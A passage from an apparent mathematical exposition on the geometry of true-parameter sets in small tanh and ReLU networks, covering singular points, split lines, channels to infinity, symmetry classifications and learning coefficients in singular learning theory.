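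The number of lines depends on the symmetry of tanh. If σ(z) = eᶻ, a unit with zero input weight outputs a constant instead of zero, and units with opposite input weights no longer cancel. Only three lines remain: (α, β, 0, b₂), (0, b₁, α, β) and the split line b₁ = b₂ = β with a₁ + a₂ = α. *Structure and Gradient Dynamics Near Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Luo, 2023) proves that, under assumptions the exponential satisfies, the exact solutions form finitely many flat pieces for any number of units. Those assumptions exclude tanh, although the tanh solutions in this example also form flat pieces.

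### Twelve crossings and a ring

The lines meet at twelve points.

| Crossing points | Number | The two lines through each |
|---|---|---|
| (sα, sβ, 0, 0) | 2 | Unit 1 copies; b₂ varies on one line and a₂ on the other |
| (0, 0, sα, sβ) | 2 | Unit 2 copies; b₁ varies on one line and a₁ on the other |
| (sα, sβ, 0, tβ) | 4 | Unit 1 copies and b₂ varies; a split line |
| (0, sβ, tα, tβ) | 4 | Unit 2 copies and b₁ varies; a split line |

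Checking each kind of line shows that there are no other crossings. Other lines can meet (sα, sβ, 0, b₂) only where b₂ is −β, 0 or β. On (sα, sβ, a₂, 0), the input weight b₂ is zero, so this line cannot meet any line where unit 2 helps compute the target, and its only crossing is at a₂ = 0. A split line has one crossing where a₁ is zero and one where a₂ is zero. The same argument with the units exchanged covers the remaining lines.

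Exactly two lines pass through each crossing, in different directions. Near each crossing, W₀ looks like the cross of a single unit, so all twelve crossings are singular. Every other point of W₀ is nonsingular. For the zero function, the singular points filled eight whole lines.

Eight of the twelve lines form a closed ring: the four split lines and the four on which an idle unit has a free input weight. For α = 2 and β = 1, its corners in order are

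(2, 1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 2, 1), (0, −1, 2, 1), (−2, −1, 0, 1), (−2, −1, 0, −1), (0, −1, −2, −1), (0, 1, −2, −1) and (2, 1, 0, −1),

and from there back to the start. The sides alternate between two kinds of move. Going from (2, 1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 2, 1) transfers the output weight from unit 1 to unit 2. Unit 1 is now idle, so the next side can change its input weight from 1 to −1. The lines do not stop at the corners, and each one continues to infinity at both ends.

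On each of the other four lines, an idle unit has zero input weight and a free output weight. Each line crosses the ring once, in the middle of a side along which an input weight goes from −1 to 1. For example, the line (2, 1, a₂, 0) crosses it at (2, 1, 0, 0).

### Walking from one copy to the other

In the network (2, 1, 0, 0), unit 1 does all the work. In (0, 0, 2, 1), unit 2 does. Three straight segments connect them without changing the function:

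1. From (2, 1, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 0, 1), the input weight of unit 2 rises to 1. Its output weight is zero, so this has no effect.
2. From (2, 1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 2, 1), the output weight moves across. Both units compute tanh(x), and their output weights always add up to 2.
3. From (0, 1, 2, 1) to (0, 0, 2, 1), the input weight of unit 1 falls to 0, again with no effect.

Moving in a straight line between the two networks does change the function. The midpoint has weights (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which give 2 tanh(x/2). K is about 0.091 there, so the expected log-likelihood gap reaches 1 after about 11 observations.

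Farrugia-Roberts calls a unit "blank" when all its weights are zero, and calls this three-segment walk the "blank-exchange manoeuvre". It is the basic step in his proof that equivalent networks with a redundant unit are connected by straight segments. A variant also flips the signs of the weights as it moves them. In the example, the networks with a blank unit are the four points where the outer lines cross the ring. He pictures the general case similarly, as a central set of such points and the paths between them, with further pieces branching off.

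His limit of seven segments, for functions that need at most half the units, is for networks with biases. His paths leave zero biases at zero, however, so the limit holds here as well, and the ring shows that it cannot be lowered for this network. Take the weights (2, 1, 5, 0) and (−2, −1, 5, 0), which differ only in the signs of unit 1. The shortest path between them is

(2, 1, 5, 0) → (2, 1, 0, 0) → (2, 1, 0, 1) → (0, 1, 2, 1) → (0, −1, 2, 1) → (−2, −1, 0, 1) → (−2, −1, 0, 0) → (−2, −1, 5, 0).

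The path has seven segments, as does the path the other way round the ring. W₀ contains only the lines, so there is no shorter path. Flipping the signs of unit 1's weights without leaving W₀ therefore requires moving the computation of the target from unit 1 to unit 2 and back.

### Redundant units and ways of adding one

The same twelve lines appear in two older works, one about removing units and one about adding them. Sussmann's 1992 paper on the uniqueness of network weights shows that a tanh network's function can be computed with fewer units exactly when the network meets one of the conditions that Fukumizu later tied to a degenerate Fisher matrix. For two units without biases, the conditions are a zero output weight, a zero input weight, equal input weights and opposite input weights.

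The target needs only one unit, so every point of W₀ meets at least one of these conditions. An output weight is zero on four of the lines, and an input weight is zero on another four. The input weights are equal on two of the split lines and opposite on the other two. Two conditions hold together at the twelve points where lines cross, and nowhere else. At (2, 1, 0, 1), for instance, unit 2 has zero output weight and the same input weight as unit 1.

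In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) start from the smaller network and list three ways to add a unit without changing the function. The new unit can have a zero output weight and any input weight, it can have a zero input weight and any output weight, or it can come from splitting an existing unit in two. Up to exchanges of units and sign flips, these produce every network that has one extra unit and computes the same function.

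Without biases, each way leaves one parameter free, so it gives a line. With one input and biases on the hidden and output units, the first two ways give a plane and a curved sheet, as they did for one unit with the zero function as the target. Splitting still gives a line, since both new units must keep the old unit's input weight and bias.

### From lines to planes

When the target becomes zero, the dimension of W₀ rises from 1 to 2 and its codimension falls from 3 to 2. As α shrinks to zero with β fixed, the twelve lines move to twelve lines inside the six planes. Four of these lie in the plane A, where both output weights are zero, and two lie in each of M₁, M₂, C₊ and C₋. For example, the line (sα, sβ, 0, b₂) becomes (0, sβ, 0, b₂), which is in A.

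But when α is zero, 0·tanh(βx) is the zero function for every β, so the lines for every β belong to W₀. Together they sweep out those five planes. The target also vanishes when β is zero, which gives the plane B, where both input weights are zero. As β shrinks to zero with α fixed, the split lines move into B, and as α varies they sweep it out.

The set of true parameters changes abruptly when the target changes from the zero function to α tanh(x) with α ≠ 0. The point (0, 5, 0, 7) is a true parameter for the zero function, but the nearest true parameter for α tanh(x) is about 4 away from that point, however small α is.

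### Double lines

The split lines are smooth away from the crossings, but the Jacobian test can't show this. Each line has codimension 3, so the test requires the Fisher information matrix to have rank 3. The matrix has rank 3 on the other eight lines except at the crossings, which confirms that those points are nonsingular. On a split line the rank is only 2, because the two output weights change the function in the same way up to sign, and so do the two input weights.

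The missing direction pulls the input weights apart. Take the split line with b₁ = b₂ = β and let λ be unit 1's share of the output weight, so that a₁ = λα and a₂ = (1 − λ)α. Now set

b₁ = β + (1 − λ)η and b₂ = β − λη,

where η is the difference between the two input weights. The changes of first order in η cancel. What remains is, to second order,

½λ(1 − λ)η²·αx² tanh″(βx),

where tanh″ is the second derivative of tanh. K is half the mean square of this change, so it grows like η⁴.

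With the target 2 tanh(x), changing the input weights at (1, 1, 1, 1) to 1.1 and 0.9 raises K to about 0.000005. Raising both to 1.1 moves the weights equally far but raises K to about 0.0023. Because K grows so slowly when the weights move in opposite directions, the split lines count twice in the equations, much as the plane B counted three times, and the learning coefficient is lower there.

### When one unit cannot quite fit

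Now suppose the target g is not a one-unit function, and let α tanh(βx) be its best one-unit approximation. The networks on the twelve lines still compute this approximation, but K is positive there, and a better two-unit network may exist. Training can stop only at critical points, where the gradient of K is zero. Fukumizu and Amari prove that every point on the split lines is critical. On the other eight lines, the gradient is generally nonzero except at isolated points.

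When the input weights move apart by η, K now changes by about ½λ(1 − λ)η²A, where

A = αE[(α tanh(βx) − g(x))·x² tanh″(βx)].

The factor λ(1 − λ) is positive between the two crossings on the line and negative beyond them. If A is positive, K rises in this direction between the crossings and falls outside them. Fukumizu and Amari show that the points between the crossings are then local minima and the points outside are saddles, provided that the Hessian of the one-unit problem is positive definite at the best fit. If A is negative, the points outside are the minima and the points between are saddles. The crossings are saddles in both cases. So moving output weight from one unit to the other can turn a local minimum into a saddle without changing the function.

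If one unit fits the target exactly, A is zero and the question disappears, since every point of the line is a global minimum.

With several inputs, A is a matrix. If it has eigenvalues of both signs, every point of the line is a saddle. With one input and no biases, A is a single number, so a split line contains local minima whenever A is nonzero. Fukumizu and Amari checked this with two logistic units and 100 noisy observations of a target that requires both units. The best single unit had output weight 0.984 and input weight 0.475. They split it into two equal halves and found that the error was larger at all of a million random points nearby.

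In another experiment, with three units and two inputs, they started training close to such a minimum and updated the weights after each observation. The error stayed almost flat for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped suddenly. In their explanation, noise in the updates moves the weights randomly along the segment of minima until they reach the part of the line made of saddles.

In *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and Sun (2026) extend this classification to splitting a unit into any number of copies. They find that splitting at a saddle of the smaller network gives only saddles, while splitting at a nondegenerate local minimum gives either a mixture or only saddles.

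### Out to infinity

The weights on a split line can be arbitrarily large. For example, (1002, 1, −1000, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both compute 2 tanh(x) exactly. Bioli and colleagues prove a bound on the weights, but it does not apply here because it assumes that the target needs all the units.

However, the region of small K around the line gets narrower. At (1, 1, 1, 1), an input-weight difference η of 0.2 raised K to 0.000005. At (1002, 1, −1000, 1), a difference of about 0.0002 in the same kind of direction raises K to the same value.

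Large, opposite output weights also let the network approach functions that it cannot compute. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, write the input weights as w + ε and w − ε and the output weights as c/2 + v/(2ε) and c/2 − v/(2ε). As ε shrinks, the output weights diverge and the network tends to

c tanh(wx) + vx(1 − tanh²(wx)).

The second term is the limit of a difference quotient, like a derivative. It multiplies a linear function of the input by a factor that depends on the input, so it is a gated linear unit.

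If the target is x(1 − tanh²(x)), then W₀ is empty, because no finite sum of tanh units equals this function, by the linear independence result of Bioli and colleagues. Yet K is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ at (5, 1.1, −5, 0.9) and about 5 × 10⁻¹² at (50, 1.01, −50, 0.99). K can get arbitrarily close to zero, but only if the weights go to infinity.

Martinelli and colleagues call such routes channels to infinity and show that the channels become parallel to the split lines. K is constant on a split line, but along a channel it keeps falling, more and more slowly. In their experiments with biases, training from ordinary random starting weights ended in channels with substantial probability on every dataset they tried, and more often when the target was rough. The result looks like an ordinary flat minimum unless one inspects the weights.

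They also studied an example with two units, one input and no biases, whose activation function is the error function, another S-shaped curve. For their target, training could end on a split line between the crossings or in either of two channels, and the best fit was at the end of one channel. Gradient descent with a fixed step size could not reach that end. The loss becomes steeper across the channel as the output weights grow, and beyond a certain steepness each step overshoots, so the weights stop near the entrance.

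## The same targets with ReLU units

ReLU units make the calculations simpler, but they give the sets of true parameters edges as well as crossings. A ReLU unit without a bias responds only on one side of zero: to positive inputs if b > 0 and to negative inputs if b < 0. On that side its graph is a straight line. Two numbers therefore describe any function that a bias-free ReLU network can compute:

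f(x) = p·ReLU(x) + q·ReLU(−x).

Here p is the sum of aᵢbᵢ over the units with positive input weights, and q is the sum of aᵢ|bᵢ| over the units with negative ones. Let p₀ and q₀ be the same two numbers for the target. Each half of [−1, 1] contributes 1/6 to the mean of x², so

K = ((p − p₀)² + (q − q₀)²)/12.

### One unit and the zero function

A single unit has p = ab and q = 0 if b is positive, and p = 0 and q = −ab if b is negative. With the zero function as target, both cases give

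K(a, b) = a²b²/12.

W₀ is again the cross ab = 0, and its only singular point is the origin. For small weights, K is half as large as for a tanh unit, because the ReLU unit outputs zero for half of the inputs.

The formula is exact for all weights, so the contours of K are true hyperbolas and swapping the two weights leaves K unchanged. At both (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), K is 1/12, or about 0.083. With the tanh unit, K is much smaller at the second point because the unit saturates there.

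Flipping the signs of both weights leaves a tanh unit's function unchanged, but it moves a ReLU unit's response to the other side of zero. Each quadrant of the weight plane therefore gives a separate family of functions, nonzero on only one side of zero and either positive or negative there. In the coordinates p and q, the four families form the cross pq = 0, with the zero function at its centre.

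### A curve without singular points

Now let the target be θ·ReLU(x) with θ positive. If b > 0, then K = (ab − θ)²/12. If b ≤ 0, the unit gives no response to positive inputs, and K = (θ² + a²b²)/12, which is never zero. So

W₀ = {(a, b) : ab = θ and b > 0}.

This is one branch of a hyperbola. The gradient of ab is nonzero on the curve, so every point is nonsingular. On the other branch of ab = θ, both weights are negative, and the network computes −θ·ReLU(−x) instead.

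W₀ is a curve, rather than the two isolated points of the tanh case, because of the scaling symmetry. For every t > 0,

(a/t)·ReLU(tbx) = a·ReLU(bx).

Differentiating with respect to t at t = 1 gives a·∂f/∂a = b·∂f/∂b. The two derivatives are therefore linearly dependent wherever they exist, not only at true parameters. For b > 0, the Fisher matrix has rows (b², ab)/6 and (ab, a²)/6. Its eigenvalues are (a² + b²)/6 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0, (a, −b), points along the hyperbola. The matrix is degenerate at every point of W₀, although W₀ is smooth.

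As θ shrinks to zero, the curve moves towards the origin, with its nearest point at distance √(2θ). In the limit it collapses onto one corner of the cross, the half where a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. The targets −θ·ReLU(x), θ·ReLU(−x) and −θ·ReLU(−x) give curves in the other three quadrants, which collapse onto the other three corners. The crossing appears only at θ = 0, when the parameters in all four corners give the zero function.

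The scaling symmetry also limits where training can end. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a² − b² stays constant on either side of b = 0. For θ = 1, training that starts at (a, b) = (2, 1) keeps a² − b² = 3 and ends at about (1.82, 0.55). *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) discusses such conserved quantities for networks with more layers.

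If b starts negative, training never reaches the target. From (1, −0.5), the weights approach (0.87, 0), and K approaches 1/12. At that limit point, K has slope zero in b from the left and a negative slope from the right. K would therefore decrease if b became positive, but under gradient flow from a negative start, b never does. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2025) calls a point stationary only if no direction leads downhill at first order. By that definition the limit point is not stationary, though the paper assumes at least two inputs. The points (0, b) with b < 0 are stationary, and they are local minima that do not fit the target.

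### Two units and the zero function

With two units, the result depends on the signs of the input weights. If both are positive, the units respond to the same inputs and q is automatically zero. The only condition is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0, whose solutions have dimension 3. Two negative input weights lead to the same equation. If the signs differ, the units respond to different inputs and cannot cancel each other, so both output weights must be zero. That leaves a set of dimension 2. Including the cases where an input weight is zero, we get

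W₀ = {a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 and b₁b₂ ≥ 0} ∪ {a₁ = a₂ = 0}.

For tanh units, W₀ consists of six two-dimensional planes, five of which also lie in the ReLU set. The exception is C₋, where the units have opposite input weights and equal output weights. At (3, 2, 3, −2), for example, the tanh units cancel, but the ReLU units compute 6|x|, and K is 6.

Most singular points now lie on edges of W₀. At (3, 0, 0, 2), for example, unit 1 does not respond to any input and unit 2 has an output weight of zero. We can raise b₁ to 0.2 and cancel the new response by lowering a₂ to −0.3. If we lower b₁ below zero, unit 1 starts responding to negative inputs, where unit 2 outputs zero and cannot cancel the response. Near this point, W₀ is a three-dimensional sheet that stops at b₁ = 0. A submanifold has no edge, so the point is singular even though no branches cross there.

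The same argument applies, with small changes, at every point of the planes M₁ (a₁ = b₂ = 0) and M₂ (b₁ = a₂ = 0). All other points of W₀ are nonsingular, so the singular points fill two planes, rather than the eight lines they filled in the tanh case.

The dimension of W₀ can differ between points with b₁ = b₂ = 0. Near (3, 0, −5, 0), the units cancel if their input weights have the same sign and the right ratio, so W₀ has dimension 3. Near (3, 0, 5, 0), the input weights would need opposite signs to cancel, but ReLU units with opposite signs respond to different inputs and so can't cancel. Near this point, W₀ is therefore only the plane b₁ = b₂ = 0, which has dimension 2. Changing the input weights at this point to 0.1 and −0.06 raises K to 0.015 for ReLU units, whereas the same change hardly raised K for tanh units.

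This W₀ is not an analytic set. The weights (1, t, −t, 1) satisfy a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 for every t. For t ≥ 0 they belong to W₀, but for t < 0 the input weights have different signs and K = t²/6. An analytic function that is zero along this line for t ≥ 0 is also zero for t < 0, so no list of analytic equations can describe W₀.

### Two units and a one-unit target

For the target θ·ReLU(x), the units must satisfy p = θ and q = 0. The table lists the solutions for nonzero input weights, next to those for the zero function.

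| Signs | Zero function | Dimension | θ·ReLU(x) | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ > 0, b₂ > 0 | a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 | 3 | a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = θ | 3 |
| b₁ < 0, b₂ < 0 | a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 | 3 | none | – |
| b₁ > 0, b₂ < 0 | a₁ = a₂ = 0 | 2 | a₁b₁ = θ, a₂ = 0 | 2 |
| b₁ < 0, b₂ > 0 | a₁ = a₂ = 0 | 2 | a₁ = 0, a₂b₂ = θ | 2 |

In the first row, the two units can split the target between them in any proportion, even with unequal input weights, whereas the tanh units could do so only if their input weights were equal or opposite. The parameters in this row form a three-dimensional sheet with an edge at b₂ = 0, where unit 1 computes the target alone and a₂ is free. The two-dimensional surface from the third row joins this edge where a₂ is also zero. The sheet has a matching edge at b₁ = 0, and all the singular points lie on these two edges.

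When both input weights are nonzero, the Fisher matrix has rank 1 if they have the same sign and rank 2 if they have opposite signs. Small changes to the weights can alter only one of p and q in the first case, but both in the second. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) calls the number of independent changes the functional dimension and shows that, for ReLU networks in general, it varies across the weight space.

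Carroll studies a smaller version of this problem, with both output weights fixed at 1 and the target ReLU(x). Only b₁ and b₂ remain, so one can draw W₀ in a plane. It is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where b₁ + b₂ = 1 and neither weight is negative. With inputs uniform on [−1, 1],

- K = (b₁ + b₂ − 1)²/12 if neither weight is negative;
- K = ((b₁ − 1)² + b₂²)/12 if b₁ ≥ 0 and b₂ ≤ 0;
- K = (b₁² + (b₂ − 1)²)/12 if b₁ ≤ 0 and b₂ ≥ 0;
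- K = ((b₁ + b₂)² + 1)/12 if neither weight is positive.

One unit is idle at each end of the segment. At a small distance r from the middle of the segment, measured at right angles to it, K is r²/6. Beyond the end (1, 0), where b₂ is negative, K is only r²/12 at distance r from that end. Carroll describes the ends as slightly wider bowls and takes this as a hint that the posterior favours weights with an idle unit. The bowls are wider by a factor of √2, but they surround only two points, while the narrower valley runs along the whole segment.

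### A bias makes room for silent units

With a bias c, a single hidden unit gives f(x) = a·ReLU(bx + c). On [−1, 1], bx + c ranges from c − |b| to c + |b|. If c ≤ −|b|, the unit is silent, meaning that it outputs zero on the whole interval, whatever the value of a. If c ≥ |b|, the unit is always active and computes the linear function a(bx + c). When the target is the zero function, integration gives three formulas for K.

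| Bias | Response on [−1, 1] | K |
|---|---|---|
| c ≤ −\|b\| | none | 0 |
| −\|b\| < c < \|b\| | to some of the inputs | a²(\|b\| + c)³/(12\|b\|) |
| c ≥ \|b\| | to all of the inputs | a²(b² + 3c²)/6 |

In the square where b and c lie between −1 and 1, the silent region is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Its area is 1 and the square's area is 4, so a unit with b and c drawn uniformly from the square is silent with probability 1/4.

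W₀ consists of the plane a = 0 and the wedge c ≤ −|b|. For a tanh unit with a bias, W₀ was a plane and a line. The wedge has the same dimension as the whole weight space. Its interior points are nonsingular because W₀ contains all the points near them. The Fisher matrix is zero at these interior points. The singular points are those on the wedge's surface, where c = −|b|.

Silent units also matter for other targets. Inside the wedge, small changes to a unit's weights leave its output at zero, so the gradient of K with respect to those weights is zero for every target, and training cannot make the unit active. Suppose a network with two ReLU units has the target θ·ReLU(x). If unit 1 computes the target and unit 2 is silent, all three of unit 2's weights can vary freely within the wedge. The scaling of unit 1 adds one more dimension, so this piece of W₀ has dimension 4. The piece where two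 active units share the target has dimension 3.

### Semialgebraic sets

If an analytic function on a connected domain is zero on an open set, it is zero everywhere. With a bias, W₀, the zero set of K, contains an open set but is not the whole weight space, so K cannot be analytic. For a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0, the third derivative of K with respect to c jumps from 0 to a²/(2|b|) at the surface of the wedge.

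The right description is a semialgebraic set, a finite union of sets that are each given by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. The wedge, for example, is given by c + b ≤ 0 and c − b ≤ 0, and Carroll's segment by one equation and two inequalities. Gegenfurtner and her co-authors give a description of this kind for any ReLU network with one hidden layer and nonnegative inputs. They require nonnegative inputs because the second hidden layer of a deeper network receives only nonnegative numbers from the first.

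Semialgebraic sets still split into finitely many smooth pieces, so dimensions and singular points make sense. But three of the tools used for tanh units no longer work in general:

- Agreement on an interval no longer implies agreement everywhere, so W₀ depends on the range of the inputs. For inputs in [−2, 2], the silent wedge shrinks to c ≤ −2|b|, which is one eighth of the square.
- The Jacobian test uses equations with derivatives, so it cannot detect an edge that comes from an inequality, and it fails where the output is not differentiable in the weights.
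- Watanabe's use of resolution of singularities requires K to be analytic near the true parameter.

Without biases, one can often fix the last of these problems by treating each choice of signs of the input weights separately, because K is then a polynomial and algebraic methods apply. When the target is the zero function and the network has one unit, K = a²b²/12 is a single polynomial, so no fix is needed.

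### Which ReLU networks are equivalent

Carroll classifies the true parameters of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and biases. The target must have no redundant units, and each of its units must have its own activation boundary, the line where the unit switches on. Any network that computes the same function on the whole plane then comes from the target's weights by four kinds of change:

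- scaling the weights of a unit;
- exchanging units;
- reversing the orientation of certain groups of units;
- using extra units that are idle or share the activation boundary of another unit.

Reversing a unit means changing the signs of its input weights and bias but not of its output weight. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, this changes the network's output by a linear function. If these linear functions add up to a constant over a group of units, the output bias can absorb the change. One of Carroll's examples has a single input:

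ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 = ReLU(−x + 1) + ReLU(x + 1).

The proof compares where the two functions have creases. If the functions are equal, their creases are in the same places, which determines the activation boundaries. The change of slope across each boundary then determines the remaining weights, apart from the orientations.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, extends this to any number of inputs and outputs. He proves that the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z accounts for every equivalence that does not come from scaling, exchanging, idle units or merging units. He also gives a three-unit network that meets the conditions of an earlier uniqueness lemma but has an equivalent network with all three units reversed. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, use the same identity to build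 the zero function from six active units, no two of which have the same activation region:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) − ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y) = 0.

All three classifications assume unbounded inputs. On a bounded range, an activation boundary can lie outside the range, where it leaves no crease. Carroll mentions the silent units that result but leaves them out of the classification. Always-active units create further equivalences. For x in [−1, 1],

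ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x + 1) − 1 = ReLU(x).

The second unit is linear on this range, so it can compensate for reversing the first. At x = −2, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

### What holds for almost all networks

Most weights do not allow such cancellations. For one hidden layer with biases and unbounded inputs, Ramakrishnan proves that scaling and exchanging units are the only equivalences outside a set of measure zero. His conditions exclude networks in which two units have proportional input weights and biases. The bias-free network with one input always violates this condition because all its units switch on at x = 0. This is why two units could share a target for half of all weight settings.

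For deeper networks, people often cite *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020). Phuong and Lampert consider networks whose layers never get wider, with at least two inputs, at least two units in each hidden layer and one output. For each such architecture and each bounded open set of inputs, they construct one network that is unique, up to scaling and exchange, among "general" networks. Almost all networks are general, but the theorem establishes uniqueness only for the constructed one. Carroll reads the result as showing that almost all ReLU networks have only the scaling and exchange symmetries, which is a stronger claim.

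The stronger reading is false on bounded inputs, because silent units occupy an open region of weight space. With two inputs from the square [−1, 1]², a unit with input weights b₁ and b₂ and bias c is silent if c ≤ −|b₁| − |b₂|. If b₁, b₂ and c are uniform on [−1, 1], this happens with probability 1/12. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) also treats the theorem as an existence result and finds further symmetries on a set of positive measure.

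Deep networks can have such symmetries even if their inputs are unbounded. Petzka and colleagues consider two units in a second hidden layer whose incoming weights are all positive. Because the first layer's outputs are never negative, both units are always active, and one can mix their weights without changing the function. Small changes keep the weights positive, so these symmetries also occur on an open set. But in a network trained on images of handwritten digits, they found that about half of each unit's incoming weights were negative, so this case is unlikely in practice.

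Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove a stronger existence result in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. Every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of weights for which any other weights that compute the same function differ only by scaling and exchange of hidden units. The largest functional dimension is therefore the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, because scaling removes one dimension per hidden unit. The theorem does not cover the bias-free network with two units, which has only one input, but the formula still gives the correct dimension, 4 − 2 = 2.

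### Learning coefficients for ReLU units

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, state that the algebraic and analytic methods of singular learning theory do not apply to ReLU because it is not differentiable. They instead bound the Bayesian free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model and prior together assign to the data. Their bound holds even if the network has more layers than the target needs.

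In *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, Aoyagi (2025) derives an exact formula for the learning coefficient of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. She divides the inputs into regions according to which units are active. The network is linear within each region, and the learning coefficients of linear networks are known. The formula is a sum of such coefficients over groups of units. The theorem assumes that the weights lie in a compact set, that the network can compute the target exactly, and that the prior is smooth and positive at the true parameter. Units that are inactive for all weights near the true parameter must first be removed.

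The bias-free network shows why a sum appears. In the formula for K, p depends only on the units with positive input weights, and q only on those with negative ones. As long as no input weight is zero, the two groups have no weights in common, so their learning coefficients add.

The argument needs more care where the regions move with the weights. If a unit has b > 0 and c = 0, a small change in c moves its activation boundary by a similar amount. The inputs between the old and new boundaries add only a cubic term to K, which is negligible next to the quadratic terms from the other inputs.

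This is no longer true at b = c = 0 with a ≠ 0. When the target is the zero function, the unit outputs zero on every input for a quarter of the nearby values of (b, c), so K is exactly zero there. The volume of nearby weights with K below ε then does not shrink to zero with ε, and the learning coefficient, which is the exponent of that shrinkage, is 0. But the unit is active for other nearby weights, so the theorem does not remove it, and the formula for a linear unit gives a positive number. The formula therefore needs the further assumption that, for all weights near the true parameter, the same units are active in each region, apart from small shifts of the boundaries.

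## How much weight space lies near the true parameters

For tanh units, W₀ consists of points, lines, planes and curved sheets that have no volume in weight space. The weights at which K is small but not zero fill a region around W₀, and n observations can hardly distinguish a network with K far below 1/n from the target. Learning therefore depends on how fast the volume of this region shrinks as we lower the limit on K. Directions in which K grows slowly affect this rate much more than crossings do, which affect it only slightly.

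### Measuring the volume

Take a bounded region of weight space with true parameters in its interior, and let V(ε) be the volume of the part where K is below ε. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive integer. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply this formula to a small ball around a single point, which gives every true parameter its own λ and m. For a larger region, λ is the smallest of these local values and m is the largest multiplicity among the points that attain it, as Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves.

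In the regular case, K is quadratic in all d weights around an isolated true parameter. The region where K < ε is a small ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. A smaller λ means more volume remains as ε shrinks. Lau and colleagues also express this in bits. If m = 1, each halving of a small ε adds about λ bits to the number needed to locate the weights.

Watanabe (1999) proved in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* that, if the prior is positive on W₀, the Bayesian free energy exceeds that of the true distribution by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives λ/n as the leading term of the expected divergence between the true distribution and the Bayesian prediction. Aoyagi states the expansion with a smaller correction of −(m − 1)/(n log n).

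### The area around a cross

For one tanh unit and the zero function, K lies between 0.71 and 1 times a²b²/6 everywhere in the square [−1, 1]². Constant factors in K change c but not λ or m, so it is enough to find the area where |ab| is below some small δ, with ε = δ²/6.

Start with the quarter of the square where a and b are positive. If a is at most δ, then b can take any value up to 1, which contributes an area of δ. If a is larger, b can only go up to δ/a, and integrating δ/a from δ to 1 gives δ ln(1/δ). The four quarters together have the area

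4δ(1 + ln(1/δ)).

At δ = 0.01 this area is about 0.224. A single smooth line would give a strip |b| < δ with area 4δ = 0.04, and two such strips that never met would have a total area of 0.08. The rest comes from the strips widening towards the crossing. The horizontal strip has half-width δ/a, so it has as much area between a = 0.01 and a = 0.1 as between a = 0.1 and a = 1. Adding these equal contributions over each tenfold range from a = δ to a = 1 gives an area proportional to δ log(1/δ).

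Since δ is proportional to √ε, the area shrinks like ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2 at the origin. At any other point of the cross, only one strip passes through a small enough neighbourhood, so λ is still ½ but m is only 1.

The logarithm grows slowly as the bound on |ab| shrinks. The small square in which |a| and |b| are at most 0.1 makes up 1% of the whole square, but it contains 18% of the area where |ab| < 0.01 and 42% of the area where |ab| < 0.001. The same percentages hold for a ReLU unit without a bias, because its K is exactly a²b²/12.

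### Two rules for finding λ and m

Drawing strips is impractical with four weights, but two rules from Lin are enough for almost every point. The first applies when, near a point, K is a positive function times |w₁|^k₁ · … · |w_d|^k_d. Then λ is 1 divided by the largest exponent, and m is the number of weights with that exponent. For a²b², the largest exponent is 2 and it occurs twice, so λ = ½ and m = 2, which agrees with the area. For w₁²w₂⁴, an example that Lau and colleagues use, λ = ¼ and m = 1.

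The second rule concerns sums. If K = K₁ + K₂, where K₁ and K₂ have no weights in common, then

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1.

This follows from the integral of e^(−nK) over the weights, which shrinks like n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). When K is a sum of two functions of separate variables, the integral is a product of two integrals, so the exponents of n add, and so do the exponents of log n. For example, u² + v² has λ = ½ + ½ = 1, and the region u² + v² < ε is indeed a disc whose area is proportional to ε.

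Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates also leave λ and m unchanged. Below, "K behaves like f", for a simpler function f, means that K lies between two positive multiples of f in suitable coordinates near the point.

Resolution of singularities extends the product rule to every analytic K. It changes variables so that K becomes a product of powers. The change also multiplies the volume element by a factor |w_j|^h_j for each variable, so 1/k_j in the rule becomes (h_j + 1)/k_j. For example, substituting u = v³t turns u² + v⁶ into v⁶(1 + t²) and multiplies the volume element by |v|³, so λ = (3 + 1)/6 = 2/3. The sum rule gives the same value, 1/2 + 1/6.

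### Two units and the zero function

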